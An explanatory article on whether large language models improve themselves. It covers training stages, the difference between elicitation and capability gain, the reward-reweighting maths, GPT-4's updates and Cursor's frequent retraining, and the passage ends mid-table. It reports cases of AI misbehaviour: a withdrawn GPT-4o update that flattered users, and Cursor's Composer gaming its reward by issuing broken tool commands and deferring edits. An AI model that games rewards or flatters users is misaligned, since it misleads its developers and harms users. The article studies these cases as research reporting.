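# Whether current large language models improve themselves, and how fine-tuning differs from training that adds capability

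## How language models are trained and what would count as self-improvement

Self-improvement, in artificial intelligence, is a process in which an AI system helps to make itself, or a later system, more capable. The mathematician I. J. Good described a version of it in 1965, when he proposed that sufficiently capable machines could help to design still more capable ones. Discussion of self-improvement now mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Whether these models improve themselves depends on how they are trained and on what "improve itself" means, because researchers use the phrase for at least three different things. A common view is that they do not, because a company trains a model once on an enormous body of text, adjusts its behaviour with some further training, and releases a finished product that cannot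 make itself more capable.

### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers.

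Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, gives the weights their values. The engineer Ryan Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the procedure. Engineers start with random weights, have the model predict each token of a real text from the tokens before it, score the predictions, and nudge the weights so that the real text becomes more probable. The score for a single token is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model rated at one half costs one bit, and a token that it rated at one sixteenth costs four. The average over a text of $T$ tokens is the loss:

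$$\ell(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_{<t}$ for everything before token $t$. To measure how good a model is, researchers compute this figure on text held back from training. They call it the pretraining loss or log-perplexity, and lower is better. It is also the number of bits per token needed to compress the text using the model, which is why some researchers describe pretraining as training a compressor.

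Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Any later training that developers do to change the weights is called post-training, and it has three main forms.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to predict them token by token. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the body of text is much smaller and more carefully chosen.

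In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a coding task, the program compares the result with a known answer or runs a test suite, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

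The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, dates pretraining in its present form to about 2020 and both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to about 2022, and counts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the major new stage of 2025. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy adds that this stage used up computing power originally meant for pretraining, and that most of the year's progress in capability came from longer reinforcement learning runs on models of about the same size. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, gives a similar chronology but calls pretraining the required foundation for everything else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the same general sequence, with pretraining followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". It also lists text generated by other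 models among the training data, so these models do not learn only from human writing.

### What stays fixed in use

None of this training happens while someone is chatting with a model. The computer reads the weights to produce each token but does not change them. AISafety.info's introductory page *What is GPT-4?* says that people gave feedback during GPT-4's training and that the model does not change in active use.

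Correcting a model's mistake in conversation does not change its weights, though users can easily think it does. The next reply usually takes the correction into account because the software feeds the whole conversation back in as input each time. In a fresh conversation, the correction is gone. Memory features save notes to a file and paste them into later conversations, so the product seems to get to know its user over the months even though the weights stay the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) accordingly counts memory stores as part of the scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools around a model that turn it into an agent.

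*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes local improvement, persistent system adaptation, and recursive development. A correction inside one conversation is local improvement, which vanishes when the episode ends. A memory file is persistent system adaptation, which carries over into later episodes. Recursive development changes the procedures that generate and select future updates, which neither a correction nor an ordinary memory file does.

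Model weights are usually fixed during deployment, but researchers have built systems that use test-time training, which updates the weights in response to the current query. Familiar chatbots don't ordinarily work this way. Companies also replace models with newer versions under the same name, and these may perform better or worse. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the model was right 97.6 percent of the time at first and 2.4 percent of the time a few months later. The model had changed in between because OpenAI updated it, not because of its conversations with users.

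### The common account in four parts

The account of models as finished products runs together four statements:

- There was one large training run.
- Later training adds little capability.
- People, and not the model, run the later training.
- Gains therefore do not compound.

Each of the four claims can be true or false regardless of the others, although the "therefore" suggests that each one supports the next. For example, a company that pretrains a new model from scratch every year does more than one large training run, but its later training may still add little capability, and people may still direct all of it.

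Post-training can also add a good deal of capability under full human control. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov compared reasoning models with downloadable weights by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models whose base models predict text equally well, scores rose about 52 percent as fast as the best open models' scores rose overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Something other than better text prediction produced that rise, without requiring a model to direct its own training.

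The statement about who runs the training could also be false on its own. For example, a model in an automated pipeline could write, grade and learn from its own exercises in politeness without human oversight. It would be running its later training, but that training would make it more polite without making it more capable.

Improvement can compound even while people remain involved. If a good model speeds up its developers' work, they finish a better model sooner, and that model speeds them up further. This could happen even if post-training added nothing, provided each model helped design the next pretraining run. Removing people doesn't guarantee compounding either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the whole research system of people, AI models and machines, points out that a highly autonomous workflow can contribute little to further progress when its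 outputs fail evaluation or never reach the next model.

People inside the laboratories differ most visibly, at least in emphasis, over the claim that later training adds little. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. His counterpart at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Either description could fit the same rise in a test score, so telling them apart requires a sharper distinction.

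### Elicitation and capability gain

A home cook whose soufflé rises one time in ten can already make a soufflé. If a friend points out which attempts went well and why, the cook may succeed nine times in ten. Guests will think they have a better cook, but the cook is only doing more reliably what they could already do. This kind of feedback doesn't help someone who has never learned to temper chocolate, because they have no good attempts to pick out. They need a recipe, a teacher, or long practice on the separate steps.

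Elicitation means getting a model to reliably use an ability it already has. Capability gain is a change that lets a model solve problems it could not solve before within any practical number of attempts. Researchers try to tell the two apart using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model with a 2 percent chance per attempt will usually fail on a single try, but it has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in a hundred.

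Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, explain why the definition needs the word "practical". A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to almost any string of tokens, so in a strict sense nearly every answer is already possible. They therefore define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce within a finite budget of sampling and search. Some behaviours are in "basins", where ordinary sampling finds them, while others are in "tails" and appear only over many samples. Behaviours behind "barriers" require a series of individually unlikely steps, long planning or the use of a tool.

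Their mathematics also shows how elicitation can pass for a new ability. Developers often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for drifting too far from its starting point. Under that penalty the ideal result of training is

$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies what is there. Suppose that a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of a right answer then go up by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that used to solve a problem once in 10,000 attempts now solves it about 69 percent of the time, which on any benchmark would look like a skill from nowhere. If its chance was one in a trillion, the same training brings it to about two in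 a hundred million, and even that is generous, since in practice the training would never come across a right answer to reward.

Li and Liu argue that a training method's name does not tell us what it did to a model. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself if the examples come from a stronger model or a long search. Under a strong penalty, reinforcement learning may only change how likely the model is to do things the base model could already do, even though it is known for discovering new behaviour and supervised fine-tuning for mere imitation.

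The boundary depends on the budget. A company with a data centre and a verifier (a person, program or model that judges whether an output is right) can make use of a success rate of one in a million, but a student with a laptop cannot. Elicitation also matters a lot to a user who gets one answer and cannot check it, because a model that is right 2 percent of the time does not, for that user's practical purposes, have the ability.

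### Three meanings of self-improvement

In the most modest form of self-improvement, called self-training, a developer trains a model on text the model produced. The model generates many outputs, a filter removes some, and the model trains on the rest. This changes the model's weights but doesn't necessarily change the training procedure. According to Deli Chen in *Never Stop Learning*, the training material must be better on average than what the model ordinarily writes.

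A self-editing system alters its own prompts, tools, memory or code, or more rarely its own weights. Many such systems keep the model's weights fixed and rewrite only the scaffold, meaning the software around the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that these systems are not necessarily near their limit, because edits to the scaffold may keep widening the range of programs they can reach. Fixed weights plausibly do impose an ultimate limit, assuming there is some best result that any scaffold could get out of them.

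In the third meaning, which is the closest to Good's, a model helps build its successor, as Claude does when it writes code for Anthropic's researchers. This work improves the next model but doesn't change the one doing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that no part of this process has to rewrite itself, and that the loop can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers.

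Recursive self-improvement, a stricter notion that could apply to any of these, is improvement by an AI system that also makes the system better at producing the next improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is plain self-modification, such as a computer virus that rewrites its code without getting better at anything. "Weak" recursive self-improvement raises performance inside a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. "Strong" recursive self-improvement improves the ability to improve, and the paper judged in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly achieved it.

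Definitions of self-improvement differ on how much humans may be involved. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require that the loop run without continuing human annotation or correction and that each round build on the one before, though they allow outside help from teacher models and verifiers. A laboratory in which researchers and models speed up each other's work would not meet this definition, however fast it progressed. It makes more sense to ask separately whether improvements compound and whether humans control the process.

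### Five questions for each case

The same five questions, put to one system after another, show which parts of the common account hold for it.

1. What changed: the weights, the scaffold or a successor? *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, begins its own classification by separating changes to the model from changes to the scaffold. A case that involves a successor needs its own heading, because there the improver and the improved are different models.

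2. Where did the learning signal come from? A contributor to the forum discussion *bootstrapping language models* reduces this to "where is new information coming from?" It may come from human raters, a test suite, the rules of a game or a stronger model. If the only judge is the model itself, the theoretical paper *Self-Improvement in Language Models* holds that training cannot create information that the model lacks. It can still help, since models are often better at recognising a good answer than at writing one.

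3. Did new problems become solvable? A higher score on single attempts does not answer this. The comparison has to give the older model many attempts too.

4. Did the gain enlarge the next one? A run of rising scores is weak evidence, because more data or computing power at each step would produce the same run. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), written about robots, proposes a control. Let the improved system revise itself once with the knowledge it has acquired and once with that knowledge frozen, on equal budgets, and see whether the first revision comes out ahead. Even a real effect may not speed things up overall. In the model of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, stronger AI raises research productivity only after a delay, part of the benefit gets lost on the way, and further improvements become harder to find as capability advances.

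5. Who ran the loop? Somebody or something chose the goal, started the training, judged the result and decided whether to keep it, and these need not all be the same party. In the forum debate *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, one participant grants that language models of the time were not agentic enough to begin improving themselves unprompted. The proposal under discussion was a well-funded effort by a model's owners, who hold the source code and the weights, to have the model generate and test millions of changes. A model could fail completely at the unprompted version and still do well in the owners' hands.

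## How GPT-4 was trained once and then corrected

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, fits the common account better than most later models do. OpenAI pretrained it in one very large run, spent six months adjusting its behaviour, and then sold access to it. In the launch announcement, OpenAI wrote that the model "does not learn from its experience". OpenAI's published exam results also suggest that the later training added little capability, although the exams cover a narrow range of tasks.

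### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) briefly describes two stages of training. GPT-4 first learned to predict the next token in public and licensed data, and OpenAI then fine-tuned it with RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. Most of the pretraining data dates from September 2021 or earlier, and the pretraining data included part of the training set for GSM-8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. The report's credits list people responsible for "synthetic data" and a "data flywheel" but don't explain either term.

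A pretraining run of that size leaves little room for trial and error, so OpenAI's engineers wanted to know beforehand how it would turn out. They trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a curve to the results:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is the computing power, $L$ is the final loss, $a$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, and $c$ is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. The small runs used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the large run began, without looking at its partial results, and the prediction was accurate. They also predicted how often GPT-4 would write correct code for groups of problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The pretraining run therefore reached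 the loss its designers had planned for, and the model had no part in the planning.

To see what RLHF had changed, OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of its exams to the base model and to the RLHF model. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0 percent. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's capabilities came mainly from pretraining, and added that RLHF lowers exam scores unless developers work to prevent it. However, the base model needed carefully written prompts to get it to answer the questions, so in this respect RLHF elicited capabilities the model already had.

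The comparison is less conclusive than it looks from the two averages. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so these exams could easily miss an improvement in planning a long solution or checking one's own work. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the base GPT-4 did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model did much better. OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained any of the questions. Even if it contained none, RLHF could have produced this gain too by eliciting knowledge the base model already had. For example, one question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the base model's training data, which included much of the web, surely contained both the proverb and the facts about dogs.

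RLHF also worsened GPT-4's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it gives its answers match how often those answers are right. When the base model gave an answer a probability of 70 percent, the answer was right about 70 percent of the time. OpenAI found that the match was much less close after post-training.

GPT-4 supplied part of its own training signal. During RLHF, OpenAI had GPT-4 classify some of the answers produced in training using a rubric, with categories that included a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, and an answer with disallowed content. OpenAI used these classifications as an extra reward on safety-related prompts to improve the model's refusals. In the forum debate *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, one commenter points out that outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-4 already produces training data for its own fine-tuning. OpenAI's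 account confirms that it did so in a limited way, by grading some of its own training answers. People chose the prompts, wrote the rubric and decided whether to keep the result.

### How small the fine-tuning was

OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it used to fine-tune GPT-4. The best public figures from the period are for InstructGPT, a version of the earlier model GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned by the same general method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps, for which OpenAI hired about 40 contractors.

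1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. The difference between two scores represents the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other, so a gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring answer should win about 73 percent of the time.
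3. The fine-tuned GPT-3 answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, sustained for a day. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, about 0.13 percent of the pretraining figure, and reinforcement learning took 60, about 1.6 percent. Training the reward model added roughly another 0.2 percent, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

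Fine-tuning can have a large effect even when it uses a small share of the computing power. The contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that, on the measures where the small model won, fine-tuning was worth more than a 130-fold increase in the computing power used for pretraining. The same fine-tuning brought little or no improvement on standard language benchmarks.

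Some benchmark scores fell, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. OpenAI may have meant this sort of work when it later referred to "active effort" with GPT-4.

InstructGPT could also summarise code and sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained very few such examples. GPT-3 could already do these things, but it needed more careful prompting. Fine-tuning appears to have strengthened a tendency to follow instructions that carried over from one kind of task to another.

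### Why training under a penalty mostly reweights

The mathematics of this kind of reinforcement learning helps to explain why the exam scores barely moved. For a given prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the starting model's probability of answer $y$, let $q(y)$ be the trained model's probability, and let $R(y)$ be the reward. Developers look for the $q$ that maximises

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

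The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting model and is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best possible $q$ looks like, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the algebra line by line. Since $R/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{R/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

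$$J(q) = \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{q(y)}$$

The numerator is almost a set of probabilities, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Let $Z$ be its total over all answers, and let $q^*(y) = p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}/Z$. Then

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{q^*(y)}$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on $q$. The remaining sum is the divergence between $q$ and $q^*$, which can't be negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best trained model is therefore $q^*$, given by the reweighting formula that Li and Liu use to separate elicitation from capability gain. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the result holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a program that checks answers.

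If right answers again earn 1 and wrong ones 0, but $\beta$ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^5$, or about 148. If the model was right 1 percent of the time before training, its odds rise from 1 to 99 to 148 to 99, so it is now right 60 percent of the time. If it was right once in a million attempts, it is now right about 0.015 percent of the time.

A filter could have the same effect without any training. It would keep every right answer sampled from the starting model and one in 148 of the wrong ones. If the starting model is right 1 percent of the time, the filter keeps on average one right answer and two-thirds of a wrong one out of every hundred, so about 60 percent of what it keeps is right. Every answer still comes from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues treat fine-tuning and this kind of filtering as two ways of approximating the same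 target.

The formula also suggests how RLHF could have damaged GPT-4's calibration without changing its exam scores, though OpenAI gave no explanation. Suppose the base model gives 60 percent to option A and 40 percent to option B, and A is right on 60 percent of such questions. If the reward model scores A 0.4 higher than B, training raises the probability of A to 92 percent. The model still picks A, so its exam score stays the same, but it is now far too confident.

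Developers can get around the limit on rare answers by repeating the process. After one round they can make the trained model the new starting point, so that the penalty measures distance from there, and train again. Every round multiplies the odds by another 148:

| Chance of a right answer at the start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
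| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 77% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 6.7 billion | 1 in 45 million | 1 in 306,000 |

Weakening the penalty has the same effect as adding rounds, since two rounds with $\beta$ at 0.2 equal one round with $\beta$ at 0.1. If developers keep the penalty tied to the original model, repetition achieves less. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO, an algorithm that developers often use when a program checks the answers, and proves that, under mild assumptions, repeated rounds settle at a fixed success rate higher than the original model's.

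Korbak and colleagues show that without any penalty, the ideal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answer and give that answer every time. In practice, models pushed too far in this direction become repetitive and less fluent.

The table assumes that training finds the right answers, but it usually won't find rare ones. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes over about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight attempts per prompt. An answer that the model gives once in a million attempts has about a 1 in 125,000 chance of appearing in eight.

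The derivation also treats every prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on easy problems can change how it handles hard ones it has never solved. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) gives some evidence on this from models taken partway through pretraining and then trained with reinforcement learning. The more test problems a model could solve within $k$ attempts beforehand, the more it could solve afterwards, as the reweighting account predicts. Reinforcement learning also raised pass@32, which the paper takes as a sign that training expanded the model's range. This increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because reweighting alone can also raise pass@32. If reweighting raises the success rate on a problem from 1 percent to 60 percent, pass@32 rises from 28 percent to nearly 100.

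### What a thousand examples can do

If fine-tuning mostly selects among behaviours that a model already has, a small number of good examples might be enough. In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43 percent of the time. Adding 30 example conversations to the training data made the model much better at conversations of several turns.

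Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Two years later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result for mathematical reasoning in *s1*. They chose 1,000 difficult, varied and well-written questions from the 59,000 they had collected, then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on worked solutions to them. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which has 30 problems, rose from 27 percent to 50 percent. It reached 57 percent when the researchers extended the model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would otherwise have stopped. Training on all 59,000 questions did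 little better than training on the chosen 1,000.

Neither experiment isolates what a thousand examples can do for a model that has only been pretrained on ordinary text. Alibaba had already given the starting model in *s1* extensive post-training, and the worked solutions came from a stronger Google reasoning model. A thousand long solutions from that model could well teach some mathematics. They could also just train the starting model to work at length and check its answers, using skills it already had. The second explanation is favoured by how little 58,000 further examples added, and by the gain from the word "Wait", which changed no weights.

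Another weakness of *LIMA* is that its main evidence is human preference. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models competitive with ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training examples did not cover. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style more than its accuracy. This fits the idea that a little fine-tuning mainly changes style, but it also means that human ratings are a poor test of whether a model has gained abilities.

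Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned models from several families on growing numbers of examples and scored them on tests with objectively right answers. A handful of examples was enough to teach the format, but scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising with more examples, roughly along a power law like those that describe pretraining. With suitable fine-tuning, the models also became better at using facts that had not been in their pretraining data. These results contradict the strong version of the hypothesis, in which all later training is superficial, but are consistent with the weaker claim that style and format need very few examples.

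*Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), a doctoral thesis by Zitong Yang, one of the researchers behind *s1*, describes learning new knowledge from small specialised collections of text as highly inefficient. Yang proposes having a model rewrite a small collection into a much larger and more varied one, then training on the result.

### The prime-number test

OpenAI continued to change GPT-4 after releasing it, and the best-known outside measurement of these changes is the prime-number test mentioned earlier. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?", GPT-4's accuracy fell almost to zero, while the cheaper GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4 percent to 86.8 percent.

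Chen and colleagues prompted the models to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 usually wrote out a procedure, and its answers averaged 821 characters. In June the average was under four characters, because the model generally replied only "No". The researchers suggested that this change could explain the fall in accuracy.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers a simpler explanation. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor asked the same question about 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, leaving out numbers with small factors that would give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. On a test with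 equal numbers of primes and composites, both versions would score close to 50 percent, the score expected from random guessing.

In its long answers from March, GPT-4 mostly only appeared to work through the problem. In one that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, it correctly listed the primes it needed to try as divisors of 19,997, then answered that none of them worked, without testing any. Kapoor told Scientific American that OpenAI might have fine-tuned the model on data with fewer primes and more composites, which would have changed its default guess. This is speculation, because OpenAI did not disclose what it had changed.

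The programming test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52 percent to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Chen and colleagues counted such answers as failures even if the code inside was correct. On visual puzzles, where formatting mattered less, the two versions gave identical answers more than 90 percent of the time, and the June version scored about 2 percentage points higher.

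Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the data showed no loss of capability. Their explanation was a version of the common account that a chatbot acquires its capabilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning can "elicit and suppress" them. Their test of composite numbers supports this account for one update and one task, at which GPT-4 had little capability before the update.

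The distinction mattered less to users. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted that people needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability out of the model. Software built around the old behaviour could break overnight. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that an update could worsen performance on some tasks even when most of its measurements improved.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

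OpenAI revealed much more about an update to GPT-4o, a later model in ChatGPT, after the update went wrong. The updated model, released in April 2025, flattered users, agreed with their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

By then OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness, and each involved new post-training. The example answers for supervised fine-tuning come from people or existing models. The reinforcement learning combines several rewards, such as those for answers that are correct, safe and liked by users. The people who set the relative weights of these rewards largely determine how the model behaves.

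The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Even a small extra reward can have a large effect. In the reweighting formula, with $\beta$ at 0.2 as in the earlier example, an extra reward of 0.2 for agreeable answers multiplies their odds by 2.7, and an extra 0.6 multiplies them by 20. The base model doesn't need to learn anything new about flattery for this to happen, because its training text already contained plenty of it.

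OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

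Users supplied part of the learning signal, and OpenAI's staff made every important decision, including overruling their own testers. A faster or more automatic loop of this kind would not necessarily have produced a better model. The update did well on OpenAI's measures, and the company stopped it because people noticed something those measures did not capture.

### Retraining every few hours

The company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, retrains its Tab model on users' behaviour much more often. The model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a single key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* reports that the company handles over 400 million Tab requests a day and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. The post describes this as unusual because most other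 providers release a new model every few months.

The post explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the average reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has at least a 25 percent chance of being accepted. After this training, the model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both changes are relative to the old model, users accepted almost as many suggestions as before, or very slightly more ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). Nearly all of the measured improvement came from holding back suggestions that users would have rejected. That makes the product more pleasant to use, but it doesn't require the model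 to write any code it couldn't write before.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. According to Sequoia Capital, which interviewed one of Composer's developers, Cursor built it by further training an open-source base model, so someone else had done the pretraining. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good.

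In a comparison between groups of users, Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are useful but modest for a system that can update itself several times a day. Frequent updates keep the training data fresh, because each version learns from sessions that it or a very recent version produced. But they don't make each improvement larger than the last, and the company says the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches of data to make any progress.

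Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, such as a request to read a file. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor's staff noticed this and began counting broken commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits it made, but the staff noticed and rewrote the reward.

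## What the published pretraining loss curves show about where ability comes from

OpenAI's exam comparison covered only GPT-4, but in November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to one it had not released. Pachocki used the figures to argue that AI companies should agree on limits to pretraining loss, and acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors where OpenAI stood. The figures are also a rare public record of how much one company's models have gained from pretraining alone.

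### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI has tracked its models' loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured loss on its internal codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. Private code makes a good test because a model can't have memorised it from the web. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

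These numbers are not in bits, the unit in which the loss formula appeared earlier. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the calculation uses natural logarithms, where the earlier formula used base 2. Perplexity itself is $e$ raised to the log-perplexity:

$$e^{0.91} \approx 2.48 \qquad\qquad e^{0.76} \approx 2.14$$

On average, GPT-4 was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens, and the later model as if it were choosing among slightly more than two. Mistaking the losses for bits would mean raising 2 to these powers instead, which gives 1.88 and 1.69 and makes both models seem more certain than they were.

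| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Bits per token | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 | 40% |
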